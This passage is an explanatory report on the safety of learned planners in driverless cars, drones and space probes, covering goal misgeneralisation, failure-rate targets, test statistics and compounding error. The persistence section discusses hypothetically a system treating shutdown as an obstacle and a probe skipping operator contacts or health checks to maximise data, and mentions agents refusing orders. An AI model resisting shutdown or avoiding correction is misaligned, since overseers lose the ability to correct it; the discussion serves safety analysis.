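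Yang and colleagues add that comparisons help little unless the two trajectories involve a real trade-off, for instance between comfort and safety. Small risks are especially hard to compare, because if two recorded overtakes both end safely, a viewer can't easily see that one had a 1% chance of killing someone.

### Instructions in plain language

A vision-language-action model can take its goal in words, such as a passenger's request to stop at a pharmacy on the way. Hu and colleagues list following instructions faithfully as an open challenge for driving models. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* reports that changing the wording has little effect on what such models do, and that some general-purpose robot models ignore the instruction altogether. One explanation is that the images contain so much more data than a short sentence that they outweigh it. Drone models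 can also be too sensitive to wording, and one often failed when researchers rephrased an instruction it could follow.

A model that follows instructions may follow unsafe ones. A passenger who is late for a flight might tell the car to speed or use the hard shoulder, or might ask to get out in the middle of a junction. These examples are hypothetical, but a manufacturer's safety case has to cover them. Refusing every unusual request isn't safe either, because a passenger who shouts "stop" may be having a heart attack or may have seen a child that the cameras missed.

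A sensible design would carry out the instruction using only actions that the safety and traffic rules permit, much as the optimiser in SAGES does with an operator's request near a satellite. This would block the request to speed, but not a passenger's instruction to "follow that woman", which the car could obey without breaking any traffic rule.

### Goal misgeneralisation

A planner trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. If two goals call for the same behaviour in every training situation, nothing in the training favours the intended one. In new conditions the goals may call for different behaviour, and the planner may skilfully pursue the wrong one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. A car with this fault might drive smoothly through fog to the wrong place, whereas in an ordinary failure the planner loses its skill and the car might veer about.

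The standard example comes from a video game called CoinRun. Lauro Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to reach a coin. The reward was correct throughout, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles but often ran on to the end of the level without the coin.

| Case | Intended goal | What the system followed | Evidence |
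|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Reach the coin | The end of the level | Documented in a game |
| Planner given points along its route | Follow the road | The points, even off the road | A shortcut that KE:SAI changed its training to prevent |
| OpenFlyV2 at the wrong building | Reach the named landmark | A different landmark | Real flights, but probably a recognition error |
| Taxi trained where everyone obeys the signals | Obey the signals | The car in front, even through a red light | Hypothetical |
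| Probe trained where more pictures meant more science | Useful observations | The number of pictures | Hypothetical |

The planner that steers towards its route points is the closest of these examples to a real driving case. The Grand Theft Auto network is a less clear example because it drove badly as well as relying on the wrong information.

Developers can test for the problem by deliberately breaking the link, as Langosco's team did when it moved the coin. For example, they could simulate a car running a red light and see whether the taxi behind follows it. But they have to think of each link before they can test it, and driving data from a whole city contains a great many.

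### Does persistence bring long-range goals?

A wrong goal does more damage if the planner pursues it for months and works around obstacles. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2023 that such persistence comes with the ability to do long tasks.

Nobody can write a complete plan for a long task in advance, because it would have to cover every possible surprise. Anything that reliably reaches a distant outcome must therefore correct its course towards it after each setback. Soares calls this "wanting" the outcome. He uses the word only to describe behaviour, without any claim about feelings or inner workings, and treats wanting as a matter of degree. A chess program wants to win in this sense, because it works towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays.

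Soares also claims, with less argument, that the outcome a system pursues needn't be the one its developers trained it for. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people ended up wanting good food and company, and they invented contraception. A system that had picked up its own goal in this way, and was good enough at removing obstacles, might treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

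Critics reply that skill at reaching goals doesn't tie a system to any particular goal. A language model asked how to achieve one thing will suggest ways round each obstacle, then do the same for a different goal if asked about that next. They also argue that long tasks can consist of short steps that people can inspect. A car could cross the United States by repeatedly getting from one point to the next, so its developers wouldn't need to train it on whole trips and reward it only when it reached Los Angeles. For longer projects, people could rate each hour of work by whether it looked like a sensible step, so that training favoured approved steps over a distant result.

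Some of the critics concede that if developers also reward the final result and penalise any step that looks bad, they may train the system to make bad steps look harmless.

Developers partly choose how far into the future a planner's training extends. In reinforcement learning, they usually add up future rewards as Σγᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1. For a car that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds away counts for 37% of its value, and one a minute away counts for 0.2%. Training therefore gives almost no credit for actions whose benefits come more than a minute later.

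A robotaxi as a whole does persist. If the police close a road, it finds another way to the hospital, so in Soares's sense it wants to get there. But in designs such as *EponaX*, the learned planner is given the route and chooses only the next six seconds of motion. The passenger can change the destination at any time, and engineers can inspect the route. The reply to Soares is convincing for cars built like this, but would be less so for a car whose developers trained one network on the results of whole journeys.

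A probe in deep space is closer to the case that worries Soares. If it made one decision an hour for six months, its developers would need a γ of about 0.9998 for the final result to be worth even 40% of its full value at the start. People could still read the probe's steps, but their objection might arrive hours after it had acted. If the developers rewarded it for the total data it returned, it might learn to put off health checks, or to skip contacts in which operators usually interrupted its observations. A reward that left out the value of being able to correct the probe would be enough to cause this, even if the probe had no hostility towards the operators.

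This example is hypothetical, and no learned planner has run a deep-space mission. Remote Agent kept pursuing its goals through the staged faults of 1999 without developing new ones, but people had written all its goals and models, so it had no way to acquire others. Persistence alone is therefore not enough to produce unwanted goals. However, Soares is concerned with systems that can overcome obstacles nobody modelled, which Remote Agent couldn't do.

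### Vehicles that change their own goals

Some researchers deliberately build systems that revise their own goals, an approach called goal reasoning. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, explains that this is useful when the operator is out of reach and nobody can specify the right goal for every situation in advance. If somebody could, the system would only have to look the goal up. Underwater vehicles, for example, can be out of contact for weeks.

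In the simplest version, the vehicle compares what it observes with what its plan predicted. When the two differ, it works out a likely explanation and may propose a new goal. It then decides which of its goals to pursue next. Formally, a function β(s, g) takes the current situation s and goal g and returns a goal g′, which may equal g.

Aha and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory installed such a system on a 19-kilogram underwater vehicle and had it survey part of Chesapeake Bay. During the survey, their software simulated another vessel approaching. If the vehicle detected only engine noise, it continued the survey. If it also detected sonar pings, it treated the vessel as hostile and retreated to a safe point until the vessel had gone. It responded correctly in all 25 fully simulated trials and all six trials in the water.

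However, the water was calm and the other vessel was simulated. People had also written the rule that pings meant retreat, so the vehicle was choosing between goals its designers had foreseen. This makes the system easy to inspect, because an engineer can list every goal it might adopt. A learned function for choosing goals would handle more situations, but it could fail in all the ways that learned rewards can.

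Aha warns that goal reasoning is "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained". Aha's group constrains it in one simulated disaster-relief system, where the software chooses which areas the drones should survey but generates each drone's controller from a formal specification that the controller is guaranteed to meet. A drone can therefore take on a new task, but it still has to land or go back to refuel when it runs low on fuel. The designers of a probe could similarly fix a list of permitted goals, rank contact with Earth above all the scientific ones, and let the probe choose only among the rest.

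Aha also sees a use for agents that object to an order or refuse it, for example because they have information that the operator lacks. Such an agent could object when the passenger wants to get out in the middle of a junction, or when a command would drain a probe's battery. But a probe with a faulty battery sensor might also refuse a safe command, and with hours between messages, its operators would struggle to find out whether the refusal was justified.

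## How rarely may these systems fail, and how could that be shown?

Even a planner with the right goal will sometimes fail to reach it, so someone has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. Engineers already have figures for cars, airliners, drones and spacecraft, ranging from one failure in a few hundred missions to one in a billion hours. Comparing these figures directly is misleading because they measure very different things.

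### What the targets count

Companies and regulators usually compare driverless cars with human drivers. The United States had 1.10 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). At an average of 30 mph, that is about one death per three million hours of driving. The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*), but the rate is usually slightly lower in the first half of a year than over the full year.

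NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, counted 39,254 road deaths in 2024, including pedestrians and motorcyclists who died within 30 days of a crash. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, includes deaths within a year and counted 42,789. Crash totals differ more. Police recorded 6.18 million crashes in 2024, according to *Quick Facts 2024*, while the Council's estimate, which includes unreported crashes, is 13.1 million. A robotaxi company that records every minor collision could therefore appear to crash twice as often as human drivers merely because its record is compared with the police figure.

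For large airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies a limit of one in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, to each "catastrophic failure condition", meaning one particular failure that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft (*System Design and Analysis*, 2024). The FAA states that its figures aren't goals for the accident rate, although people often quote this one as a limit on crashes. The figure goes back to Concorde in the 1960s, when British regulators estimated that a severe accident happened about once every million flight hours and that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They therefore allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such faults together. Adding up every possible fault was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic ones and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

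European regulators assess many of the riskier drone flights with the ten-step Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), whose current version is in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). SORA's target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. That allows about three times as many deaths per hour as occur with human drivers, although the road figure also includes people in the vehicles. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the limit is one per ten million hours where pilots mostly keep clear of each other by sight, and one per billion where air traffic controllers separate them. SORA does not cover collisions between two drones or damage to infrastructure such as power stations.

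The operator works out a ground risk class from 1 to 10, based on the drone's size, its top speed and how many people live below. Precautions can lower the class, but if it stays above 7, the flight falls outside SORA and needs a certified aircraft. The airspace has a separate air risk class, from a to d. Together, the two classes determine the flight's specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. The same drone might need far more evidence over a city near an airport than at a remote test range. At levels I to III, the authorities may accept the designer's own statement about the design. At level IV, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, must verify the design, and at levels V and VI the drone needs a type certificate, as an airliner does.

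EASA also rates each precaution by its performance or the evidence for that performance, whichever is weaker. A learned planner that flew very well would still get the lowest rating if there were little evidence that it did.

Risk limits for spacecraft apply to particular missions and harms. NASA required the commercial capsules that carry astronauts to the space station to keep the risk of losing the crew below 1 in 270 over a mission of about seven months. US government guidelines limit the risk that a spacecraft falling back to Earth will injure or kill anyone to 1 in 10,000. International planetary-protection policy sets the same limit on the risk of contaminating the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa. There is no general limit on the risk that a robotic mission fails. NASA sorts such missions into four classes by cost, importance and similar factors, and accepts more risk in the lower classes.

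### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a car has a probability p of killing someone in any given mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below p needs enough clean miles that a car with rate p would have had only a 5% chance of managing them:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

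The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The 95% describes the test, which a car with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being safe.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was below the US rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same calculation gives 272 million miles for the 2025 death rate and 294 million for the early 2026 rate. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would cut the 2016 figure to 64 million miles.

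| Setting | Rate | What counts as a failure | Failure-free record needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.10 per 100 million miles | A death within 30 days | 272 million miles |
| Car | 74 per 100 million miles (*Quick Facts 2024*) | An injured person | 4 million miles |
| Airliner | 10⁻⁹ per hour | One particular catastrophic failure | 3 billion hours |
| Drone | 10⁻⁶ per hour | The death of an uninvolved person on the ground | 3 million hours |
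| Crew capsule | 1 in 270 missions | Loss of the crew | About 810 missions |

Three billion hours is 342 years for a thousand aircraft that never land.

These are minimums, because they assume no failures. One death during the test raises the requirement for cars from 272 million miles to about 430 million, and a second raises it to about 570 million. Showing that cars are safer than human drivers takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, a fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. If the rate were 5% lower, it would need 215 billion.

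Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars were safe by test driving alone before putting them on sale. Fleets have grown a great deal since then. But even if nobody had died in a crash during Waymo's 200 million driverless miles, that distance would only show that the death rate was below 1.5 per 100 million miles, a limit higher than the national average. Comparisons between Waymo and human drivers are much more informative about injuries, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

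Drone regulators have made the 3/p rule practical by applying it to losses of control instead of deaths. In comments that EASA published, S. Pizziol explained that the target for deaths is the same at every SAIL, but the chance that a loss of control kills someone varies. At SAIL III, about 1,000 losses of control would lead to one death. A limit of one death per million hours therefore allows one loss of control per 1,000 hours, and 3/p gives 3,000 hours of testing. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) gives the same number of flight hours. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E* sets 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 failure-free hours for SAIL 1 to 4.

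The tests therefore supply only part of the safety argument, and the rest depends on how few people are below. A robotaxi company can't rely on there being few people nearby, because its cars have to drive where people are.

EASA defines a loss of control as a situation whose outcome depends largely on luck, or which no planned procedure can handle, such as a drone leaving its permitted airspace. Flying to the wrong building, as OpenFlyV2 did, would not be a loss of control if the drone stayed inside that airspace and a pilot could take over, so a drone could fail half its missions and still meet the safety target.

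### When past miles stop counting

The zero-failure rule works only if the next mile is like the miles already driven, and new software breaks that assumption. If a fleet drives 15 million miles a month and gets a new planner every month, no version drives more than 15 million miles. Even if nobody dies in those miles, they can show only that the version kills fewer than 20 people per 100 million miles, a limit about 18 times the human rate. A company can argue that most of the old evidence still applies after a small change, but even a small change to a network's training can alter its behaviour in situations that nobody checked. The UK CAA accepts earlier drone tests after a change only if the designer confirms that the change doesn't invalidate them.

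Moving to a new city changes both the driving conditions and the death rate a system must match. According to NHTSA, state traffic death rates in 2025 ranged from 0.47 per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. Driving 200 million miles without a death would be just enough to show that a system matches Arizona's rate of 1.50, but Massachusetts's rate of 0.57 would require 526 million. Miles driven in Phoenix also provide little evidence of how a system would handle snow in Boston. And a state's average includes motorcycles, drunk drivers and rural highways, so it isn't a very demanding standard for a robotaxi in a city centre.

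The death rate used as the standard also changes during a long test. US traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.08 in 2014, rose to 1.38 in 2021 and have fallen since.

Failures in a fleet are rarely independent. A thousand robotaxis may all run the same network, whereas human drivers make their own mistakes. If the network misreads a flooded underpass, every car that gets there in the same storm may drive in. A thousand cars that spend a dry month on the same streets also gather fewer independent tests than one would expect from their mileage.

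A road test can miss rare, severe crashes entirely. If a situation arose once every 500 million miles, and the planner always got it wrong and killed ten people, the car's death rate would be two per 100 million miles, nearly double the human average. Yet the car would have a 58% chance of completing a 275-million-mile test without meeting that situation. The usual calculation treats each death as a separate event. This hardly matters for human drivers, since the 36,297 fatal crashes of 2024 killed about 1.08 people each, but nobody knows whether deaths per fatal crash will be as low for driverless fleets.

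Supervised miles also can't show whether the car would have crashed if the safety driver had not taken over. Developers can replay the moment in a simulator to find out, but the result is then evidence from simulation rather than from real driving.

### Using simulation to need fewer miles

Simulated driving costs little, and Waymo reports billions of miles of it. But simulating ordinary traffic is a slow way to estimate a death rate. At the rate for human drivers, a billion miles would produce about 11 deaths, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. Engineers therefore focus their simulations on dangerous situations.

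In importance sampling, engineers make dangerous situations far more common in simulation than they really are, then correct the result for this. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one drive in 100,000, and the planner crashes in 1% of those cases. The true rate of these crashes is one in ten million drives, so engineers would have to simulate a billion ordinary drives to see about 100 of them. If they put a cut-in into half of the simulated drives, 20,000 drives give 10,000 cut-ins and about 100 crashes. They then weight each crash by the real frequency of cut-ins divided by the simulated frequency, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.00002 / 20,000, which is again one in ten million, but it takes 20,000 simulated drives instead of a billion.

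The method depends on the weights as much as on the simulated crashes. If drivers cut in ten times as often as the engineers believed, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. The estimate also leaves out any danger that the engineers didn't put into the simulator.

Extreme-value methods use near misses to estimate how often crashes will happen, even if none has occurred yet. Suppose a car passes within a metre of a pedestrian once every 1,000 miles, within 90 centimetres once every 2,000 and within 80 centimetres once every 4,000. If the frequency keeps halving with each ten centimetres closer, the car will hit someone about once every million miles.

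This estimate depends on the assumption that near misses keep halving steadily as passes get closer. The standard formula for the share of near misses that come at least y closer than the starting distance is (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets how quickly closer passes become rarer and ξ sets whether that decline slows down or speeds up. Steady halving is the case where ξ is zero. If ξ is 0.1, the same car hits someone every 190,000 miles, and if it is −0.1, every 135 million. Yet engineers would observe very similar near misses in the two cases, with the first car passing within 80 centimetres of someone every 3,700 miles and the second every 4,400. The method also assumes that a crash is just a closer near miss. A planner that gives every pedestrian it detects plenty of room, but fails to detect one in a wheelchair, may have no near misses before it hits someone.

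The near misses often come from a simulator, and its errors then carry over into the extrapolation. Both methods therefore need evidence that the simulator is realistic, which is hard to get for the events that matter most. Engineers can compare simulated and real driving for hard braking or minor scrapes, which happen often enough to measure. But to check a simulated death rate directly, they would need the hundreds of millions of real miles they were trying to avoid. Matching more common events may not be enough, since the Delft racing drone's simulator predicted lap times well but crashes less well.

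Draft UN guidance on driverless cars covers how to show that a simulation is credible, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A European Commission proposal for the same guidance says that no single measure can show how well a set of tests covers the conditions a car will meet.

### Consistency under small changes

An average failure rate doesn't measure how consistently a planner behaves. Suppose two planners each fail in one encounter in 1,000. One always fails when a white trailer crosses in low sun, so its maker can keep it off the road at those hours. The other fails unpredictably, when a shadow moves or the camera tilts slightly. Its maker can't exclude those conditions, and passing a test is weak evidence that the planner would handle the same scene a second later. The drone model that often failed when researchers reworded an instruction was unpredictable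 in this way. A consistent planner can still be unsafe, because it may make the same wrong decision every time.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose measuring consistency as a failure probability. They argue that AI laws require acceptable risk without giving a number, so an authority should first set the maximum failure probability and the range of conditions. A tester then takes one input, makes many copies with random changes of limited size, and records the network's highest confidence score for any wrong answer on each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the tester can use the curve to calculate the probability that a random change will cause an error. The tester repeats this for many inputs and averages the results.

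Levy and Perl report checking this method on 300-neuron networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Networks that small allow an exact calculation of the failure probability, and the method's estimates came within 1% of the exact value. The estimates took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours and hadn't finished after 24 hours on slightly larger networks.

This is encouraging, but far from enough to certify a driving model with two billion parameters. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a bell curve, and estimates of very small probabilities depend on the far end of that curve, where there are few samples or none. The averaging step can also require too many inputs. Levy and Perl bound its error using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. At 95% confidence, a margin of one percentage point takes about 18,000 inputs, and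 a margin of 10⁻⁹ would take nearly two billion billion. The method was also designed for networks that choose from a list of answers, so a planner's developers would first have to define when two trajectories differ enough to count as an error.

### Stopping safely or carrying on

How reliable a planner has to be depends on what the vehicle can do after a fault. A fail-safe system can give up its task and move to a safe state, while a fail-operational system has to keep working.

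Most vehicles need both a safe way to stop operating and some ability to keep operating after a failure. A car that loses its planner can stop, but gentle braking from 100 km/h takes about nine seconds and 130 metres, and something still has to steer and watch the road during that time. The draft UN rules call the result a "mitigated risk condition", since a car stopped in a motorway lane is still at risk. A drone can land or, as a last resort, cut its motors and fall inside a buffer zone that the operator included in the risk assessment. A probe entering orbit has to finish its engine burn even if something fails.

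Airliners have to keep flying, and their makers show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour by combining parts that they can test, rather than by flying for three billion hours. Showing that a computer fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 computers on a test bench can complete in about four months. If two such computers fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰.

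The joint failure rate is that low only if the two computers fail independently. If 1% of the failures affect both computers at once, the joint rate is 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to look for shared causes, including design errors, and treats any group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. With rare exceptions, the FAA does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable.

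This is a serious obstacle for learned planners. Two copies of one network will make the same mistake when they get the same images, so under the FAA's definition they count as one part. Two different networks may also share mistakes if they learned from the same recordings. A useful backup would have to work in the scenes where the planner fails, and its maker would need evidence from those scenes, which testing seldom reaches.

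## Why do learned planners fail in unfamiliar conditions?

Training data seldom covers the scenes where a learned planner fails. Some are caused by things outside the vehicle, such as a lorry parked across both lanes. The planner creates others by making a small mistake that puts the vehicle somewhere no human driver would have taken it.

### How small mistakes grow

Once a learned planner drifts into a situation missing from its training recordings, it is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this compounding error.

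*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) calculates how much worse a planner can do than the expert it imitates. Suppose the planner has a probability ε of making a wrong choice at any one step, in situations that the expert would get into. If each bad step loses at most one point, the planner can score up to T²ε points less than the expert over T steps. For a planner that replans ten times a second with an error rate of 0.001, the limit over ten seconds, or 100 steps, is 100² × 0.001 = 10 points.

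The square arises when a planner never recovers from its first error. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains, the first error happens at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and such a planner gets all T − t + 1 steps wrong from that step on. In this example, the average is 4.9 wrong steps per drive. About nine drives in ten have no error, and in the others the planner is wrong for about half the drive.

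*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The planner drives, an expert gives the correct action for each situation the planner encountered, and developers add these examples to the training data and retrain. After several rounds, the data includes the planner's own mistakes and how to correct them. Waymo does something similar when it trains on better alternatives to its fleet's poor driving.

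The limit then becomes uTε, where u is the largest penalty that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1, the example gives 1 × 100 × 0.001, or 0.1 points, a hundred times less than before. But the error rate of 0.001 now has to hold in the situations the planner's own actions lead to, which is harder to achieve. Also, u is small only if the mistake is easy to undo. A good driver can quickly correct a drift of half a metre towards the kerb, but may be unable to prevent a collision once the car has pulled out in front of a cyclist. If u grows in proportion to the length of the drive, DAgger's limit is no better than the original one.

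Later work has shown that errors can grow more slowly than the square law predicts, or faster. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that errors can grow linearly even without an expert to consult during training, if training uses a particular error measure (logarithmic loss), the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the network can represent the expert's behaviour.

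Steering and braking are harder to learn from recordings because they vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a machine that naturally settles after a disturbance. The proof covers planners that respond smoothly to their inputs and always give the same output for the same input. In experiments, planners did better when they sampled actions from a learned distribution or committed to four or eight actions at a time. If the machine is unstable, as a quadrotor is without its flight controller, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in errors.

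Carrying out several actions before replanning helps partly because the planner makes fewer decisions, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026). This is of limited use in traffic. A car that carried out two seconds of each plan, instead of replanning ten times a second, would make a twentieth as many decisions, but at 50 km/h it would travel 28 metres before responding to a new image.

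Compounding error still affects recent driving models. *SteerVLA* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model that sometimes changes lanes too early or too aggressively and then can't recover safely from its unexpected position. This is probably because its training data came mostly from expert drivers, who rarely got into such positions.

### Why good scores on recordings can mislead

An open-loop test can't detect compounding error, because the planner's output doesn't change the recording. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) showed how misleading such tests can be by comparing two simple planners on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving.

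One planner was a small network that received only the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other traffic. The other was the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old for following the lane at a safe distance from the car in front. All scores are out of 100.

| | Network | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop: match with the human driver | 86 | 38 |
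| Closed loop, other traffic replayed | 50 | 76 |
| Closed loop, other traffic reacts | 54 | 77 |

The network had the best open-loop score of any planner tested, although it had no way to detect a car stopped in front of it. In one closed-loop example, its small errors built up until the car left the road. The formula chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its open-loop score, but it drove safely. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that the formula may have an unfair advantage in this simulator, because the same formula controls the reacting traffic. That can't explain much of the difference, since the formula did almost as well with replayed traffic.

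More sophisticated planners also rank differently on path error and closed-loop driving score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven of them. UniAD stayed closest to the recorded paths, with an average error of 0.73 metres, but had the second-lowest driving score, 38 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had a larger error, 0.92 metres, and the highest driving score, 66. The two measures were not significantly correlated across the seven planners.

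NAVSIM, a newer kind of open-loop test, checks whether a four-second plan would hit anything, leave the road or make too little progress. Its scores predict closed-loop rankings much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But its collision measure alone had a correlation of only 0.45. All eight planners avoided collisions in about 98% to 99.5% of scenes, so there was little difference to rank them by. A developer could reasonably use NAVSIM to choose which planners to test further, but not to estimate how often they would crash.

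### Does the planner use its camera?

A planner can match recorded driving well while making little use of the camera image, because cars mostly keep moving as they were. He, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* by damaging the images given to one model, Impromptu-VLA, which has three billion parameters. The model takes one front-camera image and a text prompt describing the car's motion, including its motion over the previous three seconds.

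They made three kinds of change without retraining the model:

- **Channel:** replacing the image with random noise, or removing it.
- **Information:** lowering the resolution, or deleting 50%, 75% or 90% of the image tokens, either at random or by a method called FastV that tries to keep the important ones.
- **Structure:** shuffling the tokens, their position labels, or whole blocks of neighbouring tokens.

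The open-loop test measured how far planned paths were from the recorded paths in the nuScenes dataset. The closed-loop test used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that stages dangerous encounters in reconstructed real scenes, and ran each scenario 30 times. A higher safety score is better.

| Change | Open-loop error | Closed-loop safety score | Scenarios with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
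| Random noise | +3.9% | −5.4% | 73.7% |
| No image | +7.1% | −14.6% | 79.3% |
| Resolution cut by 50% | +1.6% | −5.3% | 78.0% |
| Resolution cut by 75% | +2.3% | −27.2% | 83.9% |
| Resolution cut by 90% | +2.6% | −31.5% | 85.0% |
| Random tokens deleted | +2.6% to +3.5% | −10.2% to −12.4% | 78.5% to 81.0% |
| Tokens deleted by FastV | +2.3% to +5.8% | −5.0% to −17.4% | 75.5% to 79.0% |
| All tokens shuffled | +2.2% | −7.0% | 78.0% |
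| Position labels shuffled | +1.9% | −15.8% | 81.4% |
| Blocks shuffled (size 4) | +3.5% | −1.1% | 76.4% |
| Blocks shuffled (size 8) | +4.5% | +8.0% | 73.1% |

In the open-loop test, the model did almost as well with no image at all, so that test measures very little of its ability to see. The closed-loop score usually fell further. The contrast was clearest when the resolution was cut by 90%, which raised the open-loop error by only 2.6% but lowered the closed-loop safety score by almost a third. In one scenario with a stationary car ahead, the model slowed down with the image but drove on towards the car without it.

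The closed-loop results are hard to interpret in detail. The undamaged model already collided in 77% of scenarios, which left little room for its safety to get worse. Deleting half the tokens with FastV did more harm than deleting 90%, and one kind of shuffling improved the score. He and colleagues suggest that shuffling may have made the model more cautious, but without margins of error, chance is also a possible explanation. The experiment would be worth repeating on a model that drives well when undamaged.

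The resolution test also resembles what happens when a camera is dirty or badly focused. A very blurred image lowered the safety score about twice as much as removing the image did. If that holds for other models, a car may be safer discarding a badly degraded image than planning from it.

### Rare objects and hazards

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested learned planners on pairs of routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The two routes in a pair have the same roads and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. Across seven learned planners, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar routes. The success rate of a rule-based planner that received exact information from the simulator fell by only 1.8%, so the unfamiliar routes were drivable.

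Better vision wouldn't have solved the whole problem. One of the learned planners, PlanT 2.0, received the exact position of every object from the simulator, and its success rate still fell from 85% to 58%. It had apparently learned to respond to obstacles with the sizes and positions common in its training, but not to avoid obstacles in general.

The planners did worst when there was a wall across the road. In four out of five cases, the wall had a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The four planners that did best on familiar routes all dropped from near-perfect scores to zero. One of them had lidar, which measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it.

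A scene can be unfamiliar even when every object in it is common. For example, human drivers seldom have to brake hard for a pedestrian directly in front of them. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into real driving images, at places that the car would reach within half a second to two seconds. They tested six models, including Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2. The best result was for Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds away, where 62% of its plans were still unsafe. Four of the models barely reacted. An ordinary detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images, so they weren't hard to see. Leaving out the cases where even hard braking would have been too late hardly changed the results.

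This was an open-loop test of single plans, and a real car would get several more chances to brake as it approached. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reports a closed-loop test in which a model kept replanning as it approached a stopped vehicle. In 24 reconstructed scenes, the rate of front collisions rose from about one in four without the stopped vehicle to about four in five with it. Replanning is therefore not enough if the planner repeats the same mistake each time.

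### Simulators, wording and deliberate attacks

Training in simulation also creates a distribution shift. Simulated images lack some of the noise and clutter of real ones, simulated vehicles respond a little differently to commands, and simulated pedestrians do only what they were programmed or trained to do. A planner can come to depend on any of these features. The drone model AutoFly, for example, collided more often in real flights than in simulated ones, though part of that difference may come from the choice of test sites, because the real and simulated flights used different courses.

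The gap can also make a planner look worse than it is. A model trained on real images may do badly in CARLA because the graphics are unfamiliar, which is why Theodoridis and colleagues edited real scenes instead. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their results carry over directly to real roads. Their paired routes are still informative because both routes in a pair have the same artificial graphics, so any difference in the planner's performance between them must come from something else.

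Models that take instructions can plan differently when an instruction is reworded, even if its meaning and the scene stay the same. Given pairs of instructions, the drone model built by Zhou and colleagues succeeded with both in 56.4% of pairs with different meanings, but in only 38.2% of pairs with the same meaning.

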